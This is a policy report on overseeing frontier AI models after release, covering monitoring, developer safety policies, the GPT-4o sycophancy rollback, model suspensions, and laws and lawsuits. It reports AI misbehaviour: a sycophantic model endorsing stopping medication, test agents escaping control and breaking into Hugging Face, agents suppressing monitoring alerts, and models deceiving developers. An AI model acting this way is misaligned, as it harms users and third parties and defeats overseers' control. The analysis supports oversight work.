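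A single AI-assisted fraud could leave evidence with three organisations, none of which would have enough to recognise it alone. The model's developer sees an account drafting 5,000 polite letters. The company whose software sends the letters sees that they all go to pensioners. The bank sees the pensioners' money disappear, but has no reason to suspect an AI model.

Vadlamani and colleagues conclude that no single group has a complete view of a model. A developer's own staff can examine the model and its training, while outside researchers and users can usually only send it requests and see its answers. But users run into failures that controlled tests miss.

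#### What privacy, outside hosting and released weights hide

Some business customers have contracts that stop the developer from storing their conversations. Automatic filters can still check each request as it arrives, but staff cannot search old ones. If someone discovers a new jailbreak four months after release, the developer cannot find out which of these customers had already used it.

When a cloud company hosts the model, that company may keep the usage records, and the developer may learn little beyond the volume of use. A developer that has released the weights may know only how often people downloaded them from a public site.

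In November 2026, OpenAI said it monitored frontier models across "most" internal and external deployment settings, including all internal deployments in which models use tools. If a developer monitors 90% of use and misuse is spread evenly, it can examine 90% of the misuse. Attackers who know which settings are unmonitored will use those, and the developer may then see very little of what they do.

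Privacy rightly limits monitoring, because people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and employers. Even a very accurate filter would expose many harmless conversations to human reviewers. Suppose 100 of 10 million daily conversations are dangerous, and a filter catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Reviewers would receive 99 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. A second automatic check could reduce the number of harmless ones, but it would also miss a few more dangerous ones.

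### Tracking danger and safeguards together

Campos and colleagues propose a more exact way to compare evidence with assumptions, which includes a fixed limit on risk, or risk tolerance. For example, the limit could be a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They would prefer regulators to set this limit, as happens in aviation.

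The developer then tracks two measurements. A key risk indicator, such as the model's score on a set of hacking tasks, approximates the danger. A key control indicator, such as the share of dangerous requests the safeguards stop, approximates the strength of those safeguards. Whenever the risk indicator reaches a threshold, the control indicator must meet a matching minimum. The developer's risk tolerance and the level of danger together determine how strong the safeguards must be.

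A simple version of the calculation, with invented numbers, multiplies three quantities:

disasters per year = attempts × bypass rate × chance that a bypass leads to disaster

Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 disasters a year, or one a century, and attackers make 500 serious attempts a year. If the model scores below 60% on the hacking tasks, experts think one bypass in 1,000 would lead to disaster, so the bypass rate can be as high as 0.01 / (500 × 0.001), or 2%. If it scores 60% or above, they think one in 200 would, so the limit falls to 0.4%.

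A developer releases a model that scores 50%, with a safeguard bypass rate of 1%, which is within the limit. Six months later, a customer writes better supporting software, which raises the model's score to 62%. The risk is now two and a half times the tolerance, but a developer that tracked only its safeguards would miss the increase because the bypass rate is still 1%.

The least reliable estimate is the chance that a bypass leads to disaster, because no one can observe it directly. Campos and colleagues suggest estimating such probabilities with Delphi surveys, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. They also concede that developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so the main thing developers can control is how capable their models are. This is a particular problem after release, when developers can reduce what people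 can do with a model only by removing features or access.

#### Measuring what the filters miss

A developer can monitor how often attacks bypass its filters by attacking its own system on a schedule. Counting the attacks its filters catch doesn't reveal the bypass rate, because that count leaves out the attacks that get through. Suppose testers send 300 new attacks a week and raise an alarm if at least two get through. At a true bypass rate of 0.1%, they would get a false alarm about once every 27 weeks. If the rate jumped to 1%, they would have about an 80% chance of raising the alarm in the first week.

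Testing works only if the testers' attacks are as good as those of real attackers. An automated system for finding jailbreaks, like the one Anthropic completed in October 2026, could help. A developer could rerun it after every change to a model or filter, which is impractical with a public reward programme that depends on hundreds of volunteers. But Anthropic's stated goal was only to build such a system, and the company set no schedule for using it.

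### What the policies promise after release

Developers' policies differ in what prompts a new assessment after release and what has to happen next. The table includes one superseded version of a policy because it has the clearest rule on withdrawal.

| Policy | What prompts a new assessment | Fixed interval | Duty to withdraw a released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2 (April 2025) | A significant change in how people can use the model, an unexpectedly large gain in capability, or evidence that safeguards are failing | None for models; yearly review of the framework | None stated |
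| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined" | Decision every six months on whether to update the report on its most capable models | None stated |
| Anthropic v2.2 (May 2025, superseded) | A fourfold increase in effective computing power, or six months of accumulated improvements | Six months | Yes, if interim measures fall short |
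| Anthropic v3.4 (July 2026) | A significantly more capable public model | Risk Report every three to six months | No unconditional duty |
| Google DeepMind v3.0 (September 2025) | A new version with a material gain in capability | None | None stated |

For models covered by the EU AI Act, OpenAI would carry out a risk assessment and update its report as appropriate after an event that could undermine its basis for accepting a risk. It gives three examples of such events: further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident.

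At the six-monthly check, OpenAI decides only whether the report needs an update. It considers one unnecessary in any of three cases:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice.

A model can become more dangerous without becoming more capable if attackers find a way past its filters. The rule on undermined assumptions may cover that case, but the six-monthly check does not have to. The exception for an upcoming release could also apply often. If OpenAI released a stronger model every three months, about a third of randomly timed checks would fall in the month before a release. Customers might keep using the older model long after the new release.

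OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for instance when it releases an updated model. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to watch for new elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed. This is useful for testing future models, but the promise does not clearly cover retesting models that customers already have.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has become less specific about how often the company will test its models. In version 1.0 (May 2024), the company aimed to test them whenever effective computing power had grown sixfold and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Version 3.0 has no such figures.

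#### When a developer discovers a threshold crossing late

Suppose OpenAI released a model in January and learned in March that it had been at the High level when released. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework provides for an urgent review by the Safety Advisory Group. If the safeguards seem to be failing, OpenAI also promises to check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are still sufficient. But no clause clearly obliges OpenAI to restrict or withdraw the model during these reviews.

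OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model without adequate safeguards. This promise could be read as continuing after launch, because a company that serves a model to customers is arguably deploying it every day. The governance framework supports this stricter reading, since OpenAI lists monitoring after launch among the ways it learns that a model needs more protection. But the company could also read "deploy" as "launch", and a customer or regulator would have trouble proving it wrong. OpenAI could settle the question by adding one sentence that says whether the promise applies after launch.

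Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to withdraw a model if interim measures could not give the same assurance as the missing safeguards. Anthropic removed this requirement in version 3.0, when it dropped its unconditional promises.

Anthropic's remaining unconditional promise is to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. That promise could still require the company to withdraw a model. If a universal jailbreak defeated those protections and Anthropic had no quick fix, restricting the model might be the only way to keep the promise. Microsoft's policy could have a similar effect, because it requires the company to "pause deployment" until safeguards catch up, and this may apply to a model already on sale.

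### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of completing its release on 25 April 2025. Users had complained that the model had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with them whether or not they were right. Some posted conversations in which it praised plainly bad ideas, including a decision to stop taking medication.

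OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People tend to like agreement, so the new signal favoured agreeable answers. It also weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Several changes that each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem.

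Three kinds of test did not stop OpenAI from releasing the update. The automated tests gave good results, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the other results were positive.

The trial is the most instructive of these because it used real customers. A staged release is meant to reveal what laboratory tests miss, but OpenAI was measuring users' approval, which was itself the problem. Testing with more users would not have helped unless OpenAI had also looked for a different kind of evidence.

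GPT-4o's original launch had involved far more outside scrutiny. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external testers, who together spoke 45 languages and had several months' access to versions of the model. A developer can't repeat testing on that scale for every update, but users experienced this update as a different model.

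OpenAI watched early use of the new version for two days and decided by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The bad version had been fully available for roughly three days before the rollback began.

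This withdrawal was easier than most would be because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and still had the previous version, so it could swap the two without taking ChatGPT away from anyone. The evidence was also easy to find because users were posting it in public.

The Preparedness Framework played no part, although OpenAI had published version 2 only ten days before the update. Sycophancy is not a tracked capability, and the harm was far below the framework's definition of severe. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, and would add sycophancy to its release tests. Failures found after release should lead to tests for later models in this way.

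### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 took longer to resolve. The US government prompted it by imposing export controls in response to the Amazon researchers' bypass. Anthropic complied by cutting off everyone's access because it could not single out the foreign nationals covered by the order.

Public access returned about two and a half weeks later, with a new classifier that US government researchers had helped to test. No public rule had required either the classifier or the government tests before access could return. Customers could not have predicted from Anthropic's policy when the model would come back, or what result would have kept it offline.

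If Anthropic is right that the bypass exposed only routine defensive work, suspending the model for everyone was disproportionate, and a narrower restriction on using the model to find software flaws would probably have been enough. But the government had only just received the report, and a temporary suspension is reasonable while officials find out whether a bypass extends to more dangerous requests, provided they decide quickly.

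The GPT-4o rollback and the Fable 5 suspension also differed in what the company could offer instead. OpenAI restored the version people had been using a few days earlier. Anthropic could not return to an earlier version of Fable 5, because the model was new and the order applied to the model itself. Customers could still use older Claude models, but those who had chosen Fable 5 for work that the older models did badly had no equal substitute.

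### Restricting a model without withdrawing it

*Deployment corrections* (2023) proposes how developers should respond when risk management before release falls short. They can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, switch off a capability, forbid certain uses or, as a last resort, shut the model down completely.

To see why the choice matters, suppose a newly discovered flaw has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage in the next week.

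| Response | Cost to customers | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Switch off one feature, which removes 90% of the risk | $5 million | $10 million | $15 million |
| Withdraw the model for a week | $70 million | $0 | $70 million |

Withdrawal is better than waiting, even though the flaw is 99% likely to do no harm that week. Switching off the feature is better still, but only if the developer already knows which feature to disable and can disable it separately. If the developer has to spend the week finding out, it may have to choose between withdrawing the model and doing nothing.

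#### Customers who depend on the model

A business may have tested its software with only one model, and even a replacement that is better overall can break that software. Hospitals and security teams may no longer have the staff or tools to do the model's work by hand. Withdrawing the model without warning therefore does these customers real harm, even though the developer is trying to prevent harm.

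Individuals become attached to models too. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers within days because so many people complained. OpenAI had removed it for product reasons, but a company withdrawing the same model for safety reasons would have faced the same anger, as well as pressure to play down the evidence of risk.

Developers can make withdrawal easier by keeping an older version ready to run, practising the switch to it, and telling customers in advance which events could lead to restrictions. *Deployment corrections* recommends that developers agree with the companies building on their models that such restrictions are allowed. A customer that has accepted this in its contract has a reason to keep a substitute ready.

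#### Released weights

None of these measures works once a developer has released a model's weights. The developer can delete its own copy and ask websites to remove theirs, but it can't delete the copies on other people's computers. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about two weeks, someone had posted them publicly, and Meta could not withdraw them.

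A repaired version doesn't solve the problem either, because users can ignore it. People update ordinary software to protect themselves, but a user who wants a model's dangerous abilities has good reason to keep the unrepaired version.

After a developer releases a model's weights, other companies still have some control over its use. Popular hosting sites can stop offering the model, which deters casual users. *Deployment corrections* also discusses oversight by the companies that supply computing power. These companies could refuse to run a model known to be dangerous, but they would first have to recognise it on their machines. Such oversight does little to stop an attacker if the model is small enough to run on the attacker's own equipment. A developer that plans to release weights therefore has to be much more confident in the model's safety at launch than one that keeps the model on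 its own servers.

### Learning from use, and harm that comes too quickly

| | Assessment at release | Continuing oversight |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer judges | One version, with planned safeguards and expected users | The model as people now use it |
| Main evidence | Tests, expert attacks and forecasts | Usage, application and incident data, and repeated tests |
| Harm it can prevent | Harm the developer foresees, including the first case | Gradual or repeated harm, once there are signs of it |
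| What it tends to miss | New uses, new jailbreaks and later changes | Activity the developer can't see, and harm without early signs |
| Possible responses | Delay, stronger safeguards or a limited release | Tighter filters, bans, rollback or withdrawal |
| Who pays for caution | People waiting for the model | People who already depend on it |
| Control over released weights | Complete, until the release | Almost none |

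The best argument for learning through release is that people use a released model far more, and in more varied ways, than any test does. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in 10,000 test conversations. If the released model has 10 million conversations a day, that failure would happen about 100 times on the first day. In an update on its safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) listed "iterative deployment", which means releasing models in steps and learning from each one, among the foundations of its Preparedness Framework.

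Release may be the only realistic way to learn about some risks. OpenAI argues in its governance framework that monitoring after deployment may work better for harmful manipulation than testing beforehand. A propaganda campaign becomes visible when thousands of accounts start posting similar messages, and a company that notices in the first week can still prevent most of the harm.

The argument for learning from experience is much weaker for the dangers that commitments to delay release are meant to address. OpenAI tracks a capability only if its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and those are the cases where learning from experience is most dangerous. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI concedes that developers may need significant safeguards against new kinds of severe harm before any such harm has happened.

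Monitoring can limit the harm from a release only if the developer can detect the problem, decide and act before the harm is complete. OpenAI took about three days to start reversing the GPT-4o update, which was fast enough because bad advice causes harm gradually. Three days would be too slow to stop an attacker who needs one afternoon to get a working exploit. Building a biological weapon takes much longer, and a person attempting it would probably return to the model many times, so monitoring could reveal the pattern and staff could alert the police. Monitoring can therefore prevent some irreversible disasters, if the preparations are slow and visible to the developer.

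A period without a catastrophe after release, like a clean test record, is only weak evidence that the risk of a rare disaster is low. A model with a 4% chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe would still have a 96% chance of getting through its first year without one. The developer has to look for near misses and keep testing its safeguards so that it can assess the risk before a catastrophe happens.

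## What laws, outside assessors and courts add

A developer that breaks a voluntary safety policy, or stops monitoring a model after release, faces criticism but no penalty unless the law provides one. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on the most capable AI models. The American laws mainly require developers to disclose their practices and follow their own policies. Of the AI safety laws in force in 2026, only the EU's lets a regulator take a dangerous model off the market.

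### Disclosure in America, a release rule in Europe

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its full requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. As amended, New York's RAISE Act covers a similar group of developers from 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", its term for a risk of large-scale harm, if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

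| Regime | Does it forbid an unsafe release? | Duties after release | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No. The developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, publish a new report for a substantially modified model, review the framework yearly | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation |
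| New York, RAISE Act as amended | No. Similar duties to publish a framework and follow it | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Attorney General; up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | No approval needed before release, but the provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks | The same duty continues, and the provider must report serious incidents | European Commission; fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and power to order a withdrawal |
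| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Yes, for companies that sign it: they go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable | Monitor the model, update its report, and restrict or withdraw it if the risk becomes unacceptable | European Commission, through the Act |

Under California's SB 53, a company could publish a report describing a serious danger and release the model the same day. It would break the law only if its own framework promised to hold such a model back, or if the report misled the public. New York's legislature went further in 2025 and passed a bill that banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final amendments removed that ban and brought the law close to California's.

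The EU's code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it has to show by other means that it meets the AI Act. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, as they do in their private policies, but the Commission can now question the result. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can use these powers only once the model is on the market, so the company still decides whether to launch.

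The penalties also differ greatly in size. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which a company with revenue of $30 billion a year takes in about every 18 minutes, so it would hardly influence a decision about a major release. The EU's maximum of 3% of revenue would cost the same company $900 million.

Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028, which would continue after a model's launch whether or not the developer had noticed a problem. SB 53 only requires a developer to describe in its framework how it uses outside assessors.

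#### What counts as a reportable incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so the rule on loss of control would not cover it. The rule on deception might, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking, not deceit. But a prosecutor would have to show that the models deceived OpenAI and that the risk of catastrophe had materially risen.

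Europe's AI Act has a different gap. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI never intended to sell the research model behind most of the attack. California's SB 53 covers more of this activity, requiring large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of that risk.

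### When a company's own policy becomes binding

SB 53 turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. The developer must write and publish a framework covering a list of subjects, including its thresholds, its safeguards and how it decides to deploy a model. It must then comply with that framework, and the Attorney General can sue if it does not.

Requiring developers to follow their own safety frameworks lets the law keep up with a fast-moving technology without legislators having to choose tests or thresholds. It also makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. If one company promises to retest its models every 90 days, another promises to retest them "periodically", and both take 93 days, only the first has broken its framework. Anthropic once missed one of its own deadlines by three days and disclosed it. Under a law like this, a company's lawyers would probably advise it to leave out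 such a deadline.

Three things discourage developers from writing weak or vague frameworks. A framework has to address every subject on the statutory list, so a developer can't leave one out. Outside groups compare the policies and criticise weak ones. The EU's code also prescribes some of the content, including risk tiers and a rule for deciding whether to go ahead, which makes it harder to satisfy with general language.

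A developer can also change its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. A developer could therefore weaken a rule, release a model that the old rule would have stopped, and tell the public about the change up to a month later. Requiring developers to publish changes before they take effect would close this gap with little extra work.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

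In February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 came into force, the watchdog group the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity. For models at that level, version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (April 2025) calls for safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal deployment.

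OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, according to OpenAI's proxy tests and internal experts. The company said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

The text of the framework supports the Midas Project's reading. The requirement applies when a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity, with no further condition. OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the rule, since the danger the framework describes is a model that works alone for long periods and evades its monitors. But OpenAI could have written such a condition into the framework from the start or added it before the launch.

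OpenAI also handled uncertainty inconsistently. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability. It had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, but it accepted proxy results as enough to conclude that the safeguards were unnecessary. It would have applied them if it had been as cautious as it was about cybersecurity.

No enforcement action over the allegation is publicly known, so the legal question remains open. The episode shows how much depends on wording, since the two sides largely agreed on what OpenAI had done but disagreed about one sentence it had written.

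### OpenAI's legal framework and its voluntary one

Three months later, OpenAI released the Frontier Governance Framework, which it designates as its framework for SB 53 and the EU's code. It is stricter than the Preparedness Framework in some respects and looser in others.

| | Preparedness Framework (v2, April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in one incident |
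| Manipulation of people | No longer a tracked category | Covered, but without worked-out tiers |
| Use inside the company | Safeguards at set levels | Only in some cases, for risks from a model circumventing oversight |
| Less careful competitors | OpenAI may lower its safeguards under four conditions | No such exception |
| Changes | Leadership decides | The legal department oversees them; material changes go to the board's safety committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish company |

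The legal framework covers much smaller disasters than the voluntary one. A cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property would fall far below the voluntary framework's threshold for severe harm but well above the legal one. SB 53 is slightly broader than OpenAI's summary of it, because the statute counts serious injuries as well as deaths towards the threshold of 50.

European law also put manipulation back on OpenAI's list of risks, because the EU's code requires signatories to assess it. OpenAI's treatment of it is still limited, and the company calls its approach exploratory. A legal duty can make a company address a risk again without producing a test that would delay a release.

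In other respects the voluntary framework is stricter. It contains two rules that the legal framework lacks: the disputed rule on internal use and a requirement to halt development at the Critical level. If the Midas Project made its allegation about a model released today, OpenAI could answer that the disputed sentence is not in the framework the law requires it to follow.

That answer might not be enough, because SB 53 separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. OpenAI also writes that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices, and refers readers to the voluntary one for details of how it governs deployment. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI misleads the public if it advertises the stricter promises without keeping them. This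 would be harder to prove than a breach of the legal framework, because the prosecutor would have to show that the statement was misleading as well as unfulfilled.

Splitting the documents has a reasonable purpose, since a company can experiment more freely with ambitious safety rules if an honest failure to meet one doesn't expose it to a lawsuit. But it also means the public can enforce the more modest promises more easily than the ones OpenAI uses to describe its approach to the gravest risks.

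In the legal framework, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk". The release rule in the Preparedness Framework uses nearly the same phrase, and both rules are equally hard to enforce. A court could easily find that OpenAI had skipped the assessment, but it would struggle to find that OpenAI had done the assessment and drawn the wrong conclusion.

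### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. According to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, it was the first suit by a state specifically over such attacks. Bonta chose much older and broader laws than SB 53. As IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* sets out, the complaint makes two claims:

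- **Unfair competition.** California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents into other organisations' systems without permission.
- **Public nuisance.** This is conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

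Neither claim depends on a decision to release a model. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta blames a failure to "adequately secure and monitor the testing" of increasingly powerful models.

#### What the state alleges

The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, the office says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had already escaped.

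In its most quoted figure, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report on the suit, adds that OpenAI had allegedly disclosed only 27 of them to the public. The gap could mean that OpenAI hid embarrassing cases, or that most of the rest were too minor to publish. The state will need to show what the undisclosed incidents involved.

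California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. Bonta's office issued a subpoena in September, and the state says OpenAI responded with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. This account comes from a passage of the complaint that CyberScoop published and The Vanguard USA relayed in *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

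OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the Attorney General.

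The point about other laboratories is a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it is a weak defence of OpenAI's conduct. If every developer tests dangerous models in poorly contained environments, a court could conclude that the whole industry is careless. OpenAI's later improvements matter more because the state wants an order governing future behaviour, and a judge may see less need for one if the company has already fixed the faults.

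Bonta's complaint also uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it, citing a report from early October in which OpenAI said that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Companies watching this case may publish less about their failures, just as a duty to follow their own policies encourages them to write vaguer ones. Compulsory incident reports reduce that temptation, but only for incidents that meet the legal definition.

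#### What a court could order

The state asks for an injunction, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties. The penalties are $2,500 per violation for each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two would owe $400,000 in total. The sum could be far larger if the court also counted each misleading statement separately.

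An injunction would have more effect on safety. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to put monitoring systems and secure test environments in place. OpenAI says it has already built both, but under an injunction it would need the court's permission to change them. The order would also have to specify what counts as a secure environment, and that definition may be out of date within a year, a problem legislators avoided with SB 53.

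No court has ruled on these claims. Even if the state wins, the judgment may come long after OpenAI has replaced the models concerned.

### Suits and orders that aim to stop development

Other plaintiffs have asked a court for limits that the safety laws do not impose. In November 2026, Public Citizen and several other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in the same court. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that they asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The non-profits also rely on unfair competition law, and say the danger has forced them to divert money from other work.

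The non-profits' request is much broader than California's. Bonta can point to specific break-ins and ask for particular controls. The non-profits cite similar incidents, but they also base their case on a possible future catastrophe, and quote the companies' leaders as evidence of that risk. A judge would find it easier to order better containment than to freeze an industry, because a freeze would require weighing an uncertain disaster against products that millions of people already use.

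Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending when the non-profits filed their suit, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. A coalition of state attorneys general also wrote to OpenAI, demanding that it stop the tests behind the breach until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The letter is not legally binding, but it asks OpenAI to preserve evidence for possible later cases.

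In June 2026, the US government's export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The National (2026) called the government's steps that month far more heavy-handed than anything President Biden had proposed. In the same weeks, OpenAI limited a release, which it described as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future models.

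Export controls worked within days, faster than any lawsuit could have. But Congress did not design them to judge whether an AI model is safe. A law with clear tests for suspending a model and for restoring it would protect the public equally well and be fairer to the developer.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though NDTV Profit, in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), quotes Trump as calling it morally binding.

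The accord adds little to what most of the signatories had already promised about releases. It mainly adds an external auditor, because many earlier policies made outside review optional. In its legal framework of May 2026, for example, OpenAI wrote only that it "may solicit" the views of outside experts. ITPro reports that OpenAI presented its agreements with four outside organisations in November as support for its commitments under the accord.

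### Four assessors inside OpenAI

Outside testers have already found flaws that a developer missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, examined ChatGPT agent. Its experts found two software vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to an attacker. When they combined these with a trick for hijacking the AI, the full attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. Software testers and AI testers would probably have missed this attack if they had worked separately.

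Unlike such testers, embedded assessors work inside the company and can examine training as well as the finished product. In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the four organisations that would start.

| Assessor | Subject | What it may see | What it may publish |
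|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, subject to redaction |
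| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents | Findings, but no results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

None of the four is known to have the power to stop a release. They can examine, test, advise and publish. Their influence depends on whether OpenAI's leaders, the public or a regulator act on what they find.

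#### Limits on access

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If Apollo's team works full time, it will spend nearly thirty times as many person-days there. The extra time matters because the earlier investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

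The new arrangements still let outside assessors see much less than an employee can. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold material merely because it looks bad.

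OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that nobody gets access to the company's internal Slack messages. She said interviews help assessors find their blind spots.

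Her criticism is persuasive, because an assessor who receives only the documents it asks for will mostly find problems it already suspected. The warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in were observations by staff. An outsider might have come across them in a chat channel but would probably not have known to request them.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Some restrictions are also reasonable, because the assessors will handle unreleased models and commercial secrets, and Apollo works with other developers. But these reasons justify confidentiality rules for the assessors better than they justify a list of approved colleagues.

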